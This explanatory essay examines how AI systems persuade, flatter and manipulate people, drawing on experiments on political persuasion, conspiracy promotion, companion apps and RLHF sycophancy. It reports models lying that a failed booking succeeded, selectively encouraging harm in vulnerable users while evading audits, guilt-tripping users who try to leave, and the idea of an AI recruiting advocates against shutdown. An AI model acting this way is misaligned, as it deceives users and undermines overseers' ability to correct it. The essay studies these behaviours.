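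Current devices cannot read thoughts in any ordinary sense. Electrodes on the scalp pick up the combined activity of huge numbers of brain cells through the skull, mixed with signals from muscles and eye movements. These recordings can help estimate whether someone is asleep, drowsy or having a seizure, but are much less reliable for identifying particular emotions or ideas. In a 2012 experiment by Martinovic and colleagues, a cheap gaming headset recorded people's responses to pictures of banks, numbers and faces. The recordings reduced the researchers' uncertainty about private facts, such as a person's bank, by roughly 15% to 40%, enough to leak private information but not to reveal the answer with confidence.

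Better results have needed much better equipment. In 2023 Tang and colleagues used a hospital-style brain scanner to reconstruct the gist of stories that people were hearing. Each volunteer first spent about 16 hours in the scanner, and a decoder trained on one person worked poorly on another. Volunteers could also defeat the decoder by deliberately thinking about something else. In 2025 researchers at Meta decoded sentences from people's brain activity as they typed. The decoder got about 32% of characters wrong with a large magnetic scanner and 67% wrong with EEG. None of these recordings comes close to the working copy of a mind that some writers imagine.

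These limits may not last, and better software could extract more from old recordings. Data externalities could also grow. Tang's decoder had to be trained separately on each person's brain data, but a model trained on data from millions of volunteers might need only a few minutes of data from someone new.

Lawmakers have begun to protect brain data. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity, and in 2023 its Supreme Court ordered the American company Emotiv to delete a former senator's brain data. Colorado and California extended their privacy laws to neural data in 2024, and Montana and Connecticut followed in 2025. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted a nonbinding recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025.

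The American laws leave large gaps. Colorado's law covers neural data only when a company uses or intends to use them to identify someone, which could exclude data from a headset that only estimates its owner's mood. California's excludes information that software infers from other sources, such as a person's face or typing. Where the law requires consent, a company can still offer a discount or a free headset in exchange, and courts would face the same question about payment that they faced over iris scans.

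### The case for paying people

Paying for data can also be a way of respecting people. A person who accepts $50 for an iris scan may understand her own needs much better than a regulator does, and a poor person has the most to lose if the authorities forbid the sale. Under Brazil's rule, the company may still collect the scans as long as it gives people nothing in return, so anyone who would have agreed without payment loses the money.

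The rule protects people who would refuse a free scan but accept a paid one. There may be many of them if payment was often the main reason for agreeing, as the Brazilian authority believed. Whether they need protecting depends on what they understand and whether they can reverse the decision. Someone who sells an hour of work gives up something limited and familiar, but someone who sells biometric data may live with the consequences for decades. That is a good reason to require clear explanations and a right to deletion, but a weaker reason to forbid payment to people who have both.

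Data externalities can benefit people as well. Suppose Ruth would pay $2.00 for her doctor to predict her health perfectly. When Ana shares her own data with the doctor, Ruth gains $1.28 worth of information for free. Ana has no reason to count that benefit when she decides whether to share, so in this case people may share too little, and paying them could help. Medical research and live traffic maps depend on many people contributing data that are of little use alone.

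World's defenders can similarly argue that reliably proving users are human would make it harder to fake a crowd. Everyone on a website would benefit, including people who had not registered. But that benefit comes from distinguishing humans from bots, which does not require one company's iris scan to be the only accepted proof.

People designed World's tokens, Neon's rates and insurers' discounts, and the results are mixed evidence of what a superintelligence could do. World's modest payments attracted hundreds of thousands of Kenyans in a week, but the offers were conspicuous, so regulators could identify them and courts could order the company to delete the data. Regulators and courts would have much less to object to if a system obtained the same information by being useful, without offering payment.

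## How well do AI systems change minds?

A chatbot can argue with people directly, without paying them or changing what their friends appear to think. In experiments where people agree to talk to one, AI now changes their opinions more than expert human persuaders do. Researchers have mostly measured much smaller effects in everyday use, probably because few people have conversations as long and focused as those in the experiments.

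### AI against expert persuaders

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with expert human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In three of their four experiments, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a partner who argued for it, and rated their agreement again. Nobody told them whether the partner was a person or an AI. The typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about a non-political topic.

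The human persuaders included 132 ordinary online workers and 87 top performers from a three-week persuasion tournament with 1,154 contestants. The researchers also hired 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the policies, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them returned for coaching and tried again.

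| Human persuaders | Effect on attitudes (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI shifted participants' views by about 13 points. Among participants who had initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to humans, depending on the group. None of the 275 debaters and online workers had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

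The coaching tool let debaters practise against the AI, see how much each of their earlier conversations had changed the other person's view, and read what the AI would have written at any point. They then made 54% more factual claims per conversation, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could easily be due to chance.

The fourth experiment tested whether people would donate money. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, which the researchers chose because the canvassers' firm had raised £824,297 for it between 2016 and 2023. Compared with the control group, participants who had talked to a canvasser gave about 7 pence more, and those who had talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more.

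These effects mostly wore off. In September 2026, 2,782 participants from the first three experiments rated the policies again, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect on them had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The humans' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Neither had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

### Speed and volume

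The AI's replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while elite debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. To test whether length and speed mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues had the AI reply at the debaters' speed and at roughly their length. Its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

The slower AI made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how much they changed people's views. Participants also thought the slower AI's arguments were weaker and felt they had learned less from it. Their sense of being understood also fell, but only about half as much.

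The claims did not have to be true, and participants who received a larger share of false ones were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had made things up.

The experiment's rules may have exaggerated the AI's advantage. Nobody could paste in prepared text, and human persuaders couldn't begin typing while they waited for a reply. A canvasser who could paste in prepared paragraphs might have narrowed the gap.

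*Just the Facts* (2026), which studied chatbots that tried to talk people out of conspiracy theories, is a partial check on this explanation. The chatbots were much less effective when told not to use evidence. Telling them to be brief did not detectably change their effectiveness, even though it cut the text from 1,226 words to 588 and the number of claims by about a third.

The two results are compatible if each extra claim adds less than the one before. Cutting claims from 37 to 12 made the AI 4.2 points less persuasive. If persuasion rises with the logarithm of the number of claims, cutting them by a third would reduce it by about 1.5 points. The comparisons in *Just the Facts* have a margin of error of about four points either way, which is too wide to detect a drop that small.

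The amount of information an AI gives explains changes in opinion better than it explains action. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), conversations with AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points. But the effects on attitudes and behaviour were uncorrelated, and conversations dense with information were less effective at getting people to act. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore told the AI in the charity experiment to focus on what a donation would achieve.

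### What makes a model persuasive?

An earlier set of experiments varied the AI itself. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 language models on 76,977 people in Britain, across 707 political issues. The table shows how many points each change to the AI added to the average effect.

| Change | Added effect (points) |
|---|---|
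| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, similar in size but with different post-training | 3.5 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model (open models) | 2.3 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model (leading companies' models) | 0.6 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Information about the individual | 0.4 |

Post-training, the further training that shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned from a large body of text, can make a small model more persuasive. One study used a reward model, a second AI trained on more than 56,000 conversations to predict how far a given reply would change someone's mind. At each turn the persuader drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest score. This raised a small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, matching a version of GPT-4o that was far larger and more expensive.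 Effective persuasion is therefore unlikely to remain limited to a few rich companies.

Personal information made the models' arguments surprisingly little more persuasive. Some models had a participant's opinion, her reasons for it and nine facts about her, such as her age and party, yet no method of personalising the arguments added more than a point. This counts against the common fear that a machine will find each person's weak spot. But an assistant could learn far more about someone from a year of their questions.

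Telling the models to use either of two psychological techniques worked less well than simply telling them to be as persuasive as they could. One technique was to present a policy in terms of the listener's own moral values. The other was deep canvassing, in which a campaigner listens sympathetically and swaps personal stories.

The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. A company that trained an assistant only to change minds could unintentionally train it to misinform people.

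GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message, and 36% to 42% of the conversation's effect remained after a month. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested newer models on 19,145 people and found the models more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least.

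### Voters and conspiracy theories

People usually know more about presidential candidates than about a policy proposal, and their views of candidates are harder to change. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested partisan chatbots before three national elections in a study that *Nature* published in December 2025. According to PCtipp's *KI-Chatbots können Wahlen stark beeinflussen*, two months before the 2024 US election, a chatbot that supported Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one that supported Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, the effects were about 10 points.

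The larger American effect was still about four times that of the television-style advertisements researchers tested in 2016 and 2020. According to David Rand, a senior author quoted in Vanguard, roughly one in ten respondents in Canada and Poland changed how they intended to vote, compared with one in 25 in the United States. Most Americans had been hearing about Trump for nearly a decade, which may explain the difference. Similarly, the ranked feed on X changed opinions about current events but not party loyalty.

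The chatbots mostly made accurate claims, but those that supported right-leaning candidates made more false ones in all three countries. Participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so the effect might be different in a real campaign (Nature Asia, 2025).

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI persuades better when it argues for the truth. Each of 3,996 Americans named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then discussed it with an AI that argued for or against it. In the first experiment, a version of GPT-4o without safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against it. The difference in size between these effects could be due to chance. The ordinary version of GPT-4o had almost the same effects, so its safeguards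 made little difference.

People who heard the AI argue for the conspiracy rated its arguments as stronger and more informative than did people who heard it argue against the conspiracy. Those who heard the case for it also gained more trust in AI. They already found the theory partly credible, so an AI that supported it may have seemed more agreeable.

Arguing for the truth did have some advantages. Arguing against a conspiracy moved 16% of people by at least 40 points, while arguing for it moved only 7% that far. A second conversation that corrected the false claims brought belief down to about 6 points below its starting level. When researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate information, its effect in favour of conspiracies fell to 4.6 points, but its effect against them barely changed.

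The remaining 4.6 points are harder to prevent, because the AI could still pick suggestive facts and leave out the context without saying anything a fact-checker would find wrong. The software in the earlier example did something similar when it showed a frightened voter only true reports of burglaries.

A fourth experiment compared four newer models, all of which were allowed to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 successfully promoted conspiracies. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the conspiracy even when told to support it, so participants' belief in it fell by 14 points. All four models were capable enough to promote conspiracies, so the difference came from their developers' choices.

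Participants in this experiment also drafted a social media post before and after the conversation. Talking to an AI that opposed the conspiracy cut the share of people willing to publish a post in favour of it by 24 percentage points. Talking to one that supported it had much less influence on what people would post, even when it changed what they believed, perhaps because they worried about looking foolish. False beliefs that people keep to themselves are less useful for manufacturing a norm, because norms depend on what others can see.

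The same ability has good uses. *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025) reports that conversations with AI reduced polarisation by 20 percentage points in an experiment, and that the effect lasted a month. New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* describes similar work in the days after two shootings, when investigators knew little about what had happened.

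### Eight weeks of covert argument

All these people had agreed to discuss a subject that the researchers chose. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied something closer to ordinary use. He randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups and gave them a chatbot for eight weeks. One group's chatbot secretly argued against the user's view of an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation at the end.

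Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these effects are equivalent to shifts of 1 and 21 percentage points. If the three groups were about the same size, chance alone could have produced the smaller effect.

Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably exaggerate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users to sit through an argument. The experiment is strong evidence against the idea that a biased assistant would quietly convert its users within weeks. It is weaker evidence about an assistant that raises political subjects itself, because the one tested discussed them only when users brought them up. The experiment also covered only one policy.

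Covert influence seems to work better when people have to think about the subject. UNN's *AI can influence public opinion even if its bias is known* reports on a 2026 study in *Science Advances* in which 2,500 people wrote about issues such as the death penalty and fracking with help from a biased AI. Their opinions moved towards the AI's, and the shift was larger than when similar suggestions appeared as fixed text. This happened with both left-wing and right-wing positions, and warning people about the bias made no difference.

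Participants in that study could hardly avoid the AI's suggestions because they had to write an essay on the subject. They may also have partly persuaded themselves by putting the argument into their own words. Similar conditions apply to a student or civil servant who drafts policy documents with an assistant, but not to most people who ask a chatbot for a recipe.

Commercial assistants already tell different people slightly different things. Shortly before the 2026 midterm elections, Princeton researchers had 160 people in five states ask their own ChatGPT accounts about the election, with the memory feature on and off. CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports that answers leaned about 0.10 standard deviations further towards the user's own party with memory on. This kind of slant pushes Democrats and Republicans in opposite directions, so it might entrench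 existing opinions but would hardly change average opinion nationally.

ChatGPT recommended a candidate in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. When researchers repeated the test after the election, asking whom people should have voted for, it named a better match in 34 of 616 answers, according to CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you* (2026). Before the election, 78% of the answers about whom to vote for cited an official source of voting information that OpenAI had built into ChatGPT, but a week after the election none did. Whatever the cause, this shows how quickly an assistant's behaviour can change for everyone who uses it.

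### Advertisements, text bots and fake accounts

The midterms were also the first American election in which campaigns used AI heavily. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* reports that groups spent more than $187 million promoting AI-generated ads, up from about $50,000 in 2024. Republicans sponsored most of them, but Democrats won by a landslide. The Texas Democrat James Talarico won despite an ad that showed him defacing a Bible with a crayon.

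*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) adds that if the advertisements had worked, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. This is weak evidence at best, because nobody knows how Republicans would have done without the advertisements. The advertisements were also short videos, many too absurd to believe, and had little in common with a 14-minute conversation.

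Text messages are a fairer comparison. Some campaigns used chatbots that could hold thousands of conversations with voters in a day. The Democratic firm Vector Political sent more than 3 million messages, which led to about 35,000 conversations (CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*), or a little over one for every hundred messages. One of the firm's partners said it had trained its AI in deep canvassing, but telling an AI to use that technique was among the less effective instructions in the British experiments. The firm may have had aims besides persuasion, since campaigns also use the conversations to learn what voters care about.

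Secret operations have struggled too. OpenAI's first report on the misuse of its models, in 2024, covered five influence operations. None scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread. Tadepalli notes that many operations had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. Before the midterms, the analysis firm Graphika found three groups of China-linked accounts on X that attracted attention mainly from one another.

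The failures that researchers know about may not be typical, since a really successful campaign would go unrecognised. The political scientist Chong Ja Ian told CNA that some operations may have gone unnoticed and that their targets have reasons to keep quiet. But there is no trace of a large, unexplained shift in opinion, so it is more reasonable to conclude that these operations had little effect.

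### Strength and reach

A weak influence on everyone can matter more than a strong influence on a few people. Tadepalli cites one campaign in which 1.7% of the voters it targeted answered its chatbot, and 10% to 20% of those stayed for an hour or more. Out of 100,000 voters, 1,700 would answer and between 170 and 340 would stay. If the chatbot moved each of them 12.9 points, as AI did in the British experiments, the average opinion of all 100,000 would move by

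$$\frac{170 \times 12.9}{100{,}000} \approx 0.02 \quad \text{to} \quad \frac{340 \times 12.9}{100{,}000} \approx 0.04 \text{ points}.$$

If everyone used an assistant, it would need to shift its users by an average of only one point to move the population's average by one point. But not everyone asks an assistant about politics. CITP Blog cites surveys in which between 8% and 40% of American adults had used AI for information about elections.

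| Source of influence | Share of voters reached | Effect on each (points) | Movement in the average (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text bot, 10% of those who answer stay | 0.17% | 12.9 | 0.02 |
| Text bot, 20% of those who answer stay | 0.34% | 12.9 | 0.04 |
| Assistant, lower survey estimate | 8% | 1 | 0.08 |
| Assistant, higher survey estimate | 40% | 1 | 0.40 |
| Assistant that everyone uses | 100% | 1 | 1.00 |

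Even at the lowest estimate, the assistant has about twice the effect of the more successful text bot. It could also renew its influence every week, while most of the bot's effect would fade within months. But the one-point effect is an assumption, and Kalla's results suggest that the effect of covert influence may be smaller than that.

The figures for the text bot probably overstate how well it persuades as well. Voters who spend an hour texting a campaign may be lonely, unusually interested in politics or already on its side, and nobody has shown that they respond like paid study participants.

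### Attention and trust

Tadepalli argues that the experiments make persuasion unusually easy. Participants have volunteered their attention, probably don't feel strongly about the subject and trust the AI by default. A canvasser on a doorstep has none of these advantages. Tadepalli limits his argument to messages that communicate information and opinions, and leaves out an AI that controls a platform's recommendations.

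Simon, who takes a similar view, cites an estimate that AI costs $48 to $75 for each voter persuaded, compared with $100 for ordinary campaigning. The estimate comes from *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025), which distinguishes receiving a message from accepting it. AI has made good arguments nearly free to produce, but the saving is modest because the estimate includes what a campaign still has to pay to reach people. Rand, whose own experiments found some of the largest effects, agrees that it is hard to get people to engage with a chatbot, according to AIhub.

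People's trust in AI can also be easy to weaken. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans discuss a misconception about economic policy with ChatGPT. A short message that the AI was biased against the participant's party made people argue back more and reduced the AI's influence by 28%, though most of it remained. Politicians who dislike what chatbots tell their supporters could easily spread such a message. The warnings in the *Science Advances* study had no effect, possibly because they didn't tell people the AI was against their own side.

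Others expect assistants like the one Barnes forecast to remove both obstacles, because users seek them out and already trust them. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) cites evidence that people see chatbots as less biased than human sources and less intent on persuading them, and so resist them less. It also warns that small choices, such as which facts to mention or which view to emphasise, could add up to significant influence.

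Political campaigns have begun to act as if chatbots can change voters' minds. Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026) describes consultants who help candidates improve chatbots' answers about them, mostly by adding information to websites that the models use. One candidate for a transport board near Denver found that chatbots didn't recognise the race, so he created profiles for himself and his opponents on the election site Ballotpedia. So far, this mostly makes the answers more informative. If it works, rival campaigns will compete to shape the sources, and voters will see only the chatbot's summary.

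Kalla's experiment is the best evidence so far on this dispute, and it favours the sceptics. If the small effects of separate conversations added up as quickly as some people fear, they should have shown within the eight weeks that his participants had an assistant. But participants may have used the assistant without paying attention to arguments about economic policy.

The sceptics' case is weaker over longer periods and for subjects people want advice on. Someone who has just received a cancer diagnosis will read an answer about treatment closely. She may also have no strong opinion and no quick way to check the answer. The evidence from the midterms and the influence operations barely applies to her, because it concerns messages that people hadn't asked for.

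### Would a cleverer system persuade more?

In October 2023, Sam Altman predicted that AI would be capable of "superhuman persuasion" well before it reached superhuman general intelligence. AI is now more persuasive in paid text conversations than the best people researchers could find. But when it was limited to human speed and length, it only tied with coached debaters. The models wrote faster than people, but each sentence was no more convincing.

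The advantage of speed will run out because people can read only so much. Six replies of 294 words total nearly 1,800 words and take about seven minutes to read, which is half the length of a typical conversation in the British experiments. If persuasion rises with the logarithm of the number of claims, doubling the claims from 37 to 74 would add about 2.6 points. The 2025 experiments suggested a simpler rule of 0.3 points for every extra claim, which would add 11 points. An increase that large seems unlikely, because claims can't persuade readers who skip them.

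Coached debating champions, who had years of practice and a financial incentive to do well, were only 5 points more persuasive than random online workers. In chess, by contrast, a champion beats a casual player virtually every time. The listener's existing opinions seem to matter more in persuasion than the persuader's talent, at least within the range of human skill. That fits Barnes's suggestion that evolution left people hard to manipulate on things they care about.

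Larger models were somewhat more persuasive, gaining 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in computing power. At that rate, doubling a 13-point effect would take about eight such increases, or a hundred million times as much computing power. Among models that leading companies had post-trained in their own ways, size had no reliable effect. These results are poor evidence about superintelligence, because AI has recently improved in many ways besides using more computing power, and nobody can safely extend a trend that far.

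Costello and colleagues' results suggest that AI can shift beliefs by more than 13 points, at least when people are unsure about them. GPT-4o moved belief in conspiracies by about 12 points in either direction. In the same short format, the newer Claude, Gemini and Grok models moved it by 16 to 23 points when promoting a conspiracy and 17 to 25 when opposing one. The experiments used different participants and instructions, so the newer models' ability may not account for the whole increase.

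A superintelligence might improve most on the tasks that researchers currently do for the AI: finding participants, choosing the subject and paying people to stay. The reward model in the 2025 experiments learned to pick each reply for its immediate effect. Researchers did not train any system in these experiments to plan over months, decide whom to approach first, or become a source that people wanted to consult.

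These abilities could matter far more than better arguments. Doubling the persuasiveness of the more successful text bot would move the average opinion by only another 0.04 points. If the bot were no more persuasive but got 10% of voters to stay and talk instead of 0.34%, it would move the average by 1.3 points.

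## Do chatbots lead people to hand over their judgement?

Companion apps and everyday assistants already have people's attention, which campaign chatbots struggle to get. Training these products on their users' approval can teach them to flatter and manipulate. Some people let a chatbot settle questions about their relationships, health or morals. But researchers have found clear signs of harm in only a small share of conversations, and in one broad experiment even a flattering chatbot made people's answers more accurate.

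### How approval teaches flattery

To train a chatbot on human preferences, a company asks people to compare pairs of replies. A reward model learns to predict which reply people will prefer, and the company then trains the chatbot to give replies that the model scores highly. This method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), can encourage sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy. People like to hear that they are right, so they may prefer a flattering reply to a more accurate one.

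*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses the problem mathematically. Suppose a user states a false belief, and the chatbot can either agree with her or correct her. Under the standard training objective, the odds that it agrees become

$$\frac{\pi_{\beta}(\text{agree})}{\pi_{\beta}(\text{correct})} = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(\text{agree})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(\text{correct})} \times e^{\beta\Delta}.$$

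Here $\pi_{\text{base}}$ and $\pi_{\beta}$ are the probabilities before and after this training, $\Delta$ is the extra reward for agreeing, and $\beta$ measures how strongly the training favours reward. If people choose the agreeing reply in 60% of comparisons, the usual way of fitting a reward model gives $e^{\Delta} = 0.6/0.4 = 1.5$. A chatbot that originally agreed 20% of the time would then agree about 27% of the time at $\beta = 1$, 65% at $\beta = 5$ and 94% at $\beta = 10$. A mild preference for agreement among the people comparing replies can therefore produce a chatbot that agrees almost every time, while a mild preference for corrections would make it more honest.

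In practice, the training seems to make chatbots more sycophantic. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites a comparison of 17 models in which training of this general kind increased sycophancy. Larger models and models trained to reason were less susceptible, so sycophancy does not simply increase with ability.

Ratings from ordinary users bring further problems. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a paper on a commercial chatbot, reports that people often skip the thumbs-up button when the chatbot asks a useful clarifying question. They tend to press it at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot is thanking them or wishing them good night. The chatbot's engineers concluded that predicted thumbs-ups were unsuitable as a direct training target, but kept them as one of several scores for choosing among candidate replies.

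### Manipulating the few people it works on

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, gave an early demonstration of where such training can lead. They repeatedly trained a small language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users played by other language models. The model had already been through safety training, and at first it behaved well in most of the tests.

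In one test, a chatbot acted as a therapist for people tempted by drugs, violence or theft, who approved when it encouraged them. Within a few rounds of training, it was encouraging the harmful behaviour. In another test, it tried to book a trip, but the booking tool failed and the user could not see the error. It learned to claim that the booking had gone through, or to talk the user out of travelling.

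The researchers then made the therapy test more realistic by having only 2% of users reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise those users from their background descriptions and encouraged only them, giving everyone else suitable advice. It did this even when the descriptions did not mention that the users were gullible.

Such behaviour is hard to catch. An auditor who read 50 randomly chosen conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user. Models often scored no worse on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Adding examples of safe behaviour to the training improved the model's test scores but did little to stop the harmful encouragement. Using a second AI to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some cases, but the booking assistant began discouraging people from travelling instead of lying to them.

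As with the simulated feeds described earlier, the researchers decided in advance what would win the users' approval. The experiment shows that a model can learn through training to find and exploit vulnerable users if they exist, but it does not measure how many there are. Williams and colleagues also tried rewarding the model over conversations of up to ten steps. Training became unstable and the model did not become noticeably more harmful, so the study offers no evidence of long-term planning.

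According to *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (2026), Wen and colleagues showed that RLHF can teach models to mislead the people evaluating them, and Williams and colleagues note that this work included real people. *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* also considers a chatbot that cannot distinguish between types of user. In theory, training then optimises for the average user, so people who want honest criticism may get some of the flattery that others reward.

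### Pressure at the goodbye

Some companion apps already put emotional pressure on people who try to leave. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, had GPT-4o play a user who chatted briefly with six popular apps and then said goodbye. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of replies to the goodbye used guilt, fear of missing out or some other pressure, ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing, never did this.

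The audit does not establish that companies designed these replies. Users create many of the characters on apps such as Character.ai, so a character may be clingy because a user wrote it that way. Training chatbots to increase engagement could also produce this behaviour without anyone intending it.

To measure the effect, the researchers had 1,161 American adults talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot answered with one of six messages, and participants could leave or keep talking. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges (the neutral reply was slightly different) and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

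| Chatbot's reply to the goodbye | Further messages from the user | Extra time (seconds) | Intention to quit the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Hint that it has one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Pretending to grab the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Complaint that the user has not answered | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Complaint that the user is leaving too soon | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
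| Plea that it needs the user | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

The hint kept people talking by making them curious, while the other messages often provoked annoyed or polite replies. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. In a sample of people who kept writing after a manipulative message, 75% repeated that they wanted to leave, so most had evidently kept their own view of when the conversation should end. Even the most effective message delayed people by less than a minute and a half on average.

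The hint is the most worrying of these tactics because it kept people longest without making them want to quit. A system that learned from both viewing time and cancellations would tend to drop the pleading and keep the hints. However, participants had only just started using the chatbot, so the results are weak evidence about someone who has confided in one for a year.

### Advice that takes the user's side

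Flattery could affect judgement more directly when people ask for advice. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did. Some of the questions came from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Even when the forum had decided that the person was in the wrong, the models sided with them 51% of the time.

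The researchers then asked 800 people to discuss a conflict from their own lives with an AI that either endorsed their behaviour or disapproved of it. After one conversation, those with the endorsing AI rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to make amends. In letters to the other person, 50% of the endorsed group apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the group whose AI disapproved.

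People also trusted the endorsing AI more and were 13% more likely to say they would return to it. A warmer or more neutral tone did not change how they judged the conflict. In another of the experiments, people trusted advice less when they believed it came from an AI, but the advice influenced them just as much.

These experiments had no neutral adviser and no group that decided without advice, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from endorsement making people stubborn and how much from disapproval making them contrite. Cheng and colleagues tried neutral replies, but readers often took them as agreement.

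Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, did include a group without AI. They gave 1,500 people a selection of 30 tasks, such as investing money, forecasting the stock market or sharing a sum with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either talked to a chatbot or went straight to their decision. The chatbot was sycophantic, offering 63% more arguments for a person's initial leaning than against it.

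Yet talking to the chatbot made people less attached to their first thoughts. The gap between people who had leaned in opposite directions shrank by 0.22 standard deviations, and accuracy on questions with a correct answer rose by 0.12 standard deviations. The chatbot apparently raised enough points that people had overlooked to outweigh its flattery. Of the 249 researchers who predicted the result beforehand, 82% expected the gap to widen.

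When Conlon and Schwardmann made the chatbot more sycophantic, this benefit shrank, but people still did not end up further apart than those who decided without AI. Participants also found this version less useful and less enjoyable, which suggests that demand for flattery has a limit.

The two studies are compatible. Flattery made advice worse in both, but somewhat flattering advice can still be better than none. People may also defend themselves harder in a quarrel with a friend than in an investment task, although Conlon and Schwardmann found no clear difference between moral and non-moral decisions. Flattery probably does the most harm to people who know too little to spot a mistake. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) found that when novices were solving problems, a less sycophantic chatbot corrected more of their false beliefs than a highly sycophantic one.

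### The users who fought for GPT-4o

In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and users soon noticed that it was praising even terrible ideas. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. It later explained that it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had probably weakened the signal that had limited sycophancy. Users in a trial had liked the new version. Some expert testers had felt something was slightly off, but the company released it anyway.

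An earlier version of GPT-4o stayed in use until August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu. Many users protested under the slogan "keep4o", and some said they had lost a friend or partner. OpenAI restored the model for paying customers within days. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so that could still have meant several hundred thousand people.

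The episode shows that an AI can gain human advocates without any plan to recruit them, and that they can change a company's decision. Such supporters would be useful to an AI that was trying to avoid being switched off. But there is no evidence that GPT-4o was trying to do this, and many of its defenders had ordinary reasons, such as preferring its writing or disliking the sudden change. They were also asking a company to keep selling a product they paid for. Little in their campaign suggests that they would have broken the law or acted against their own interests for the model. The campaign delayed the model's retirement by only about six months.

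### What happens in real conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of surrendered judgement in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. Both lead researchers worked for Anthropic at the time. They used AI to sort the conversations, so that nobody had to read users' private messages, and looked for three kinds of risk:

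- The AI could distort a person's picture of reality, for example by confirming a delusion.
- The person could let the AI decide what is right or wrong, for example by asking it whether her partner is a bad man and accepting the verdict.
- The person could hand over actions that ought to reflect her own values, for example by sending a break-up message that the AI wrote.

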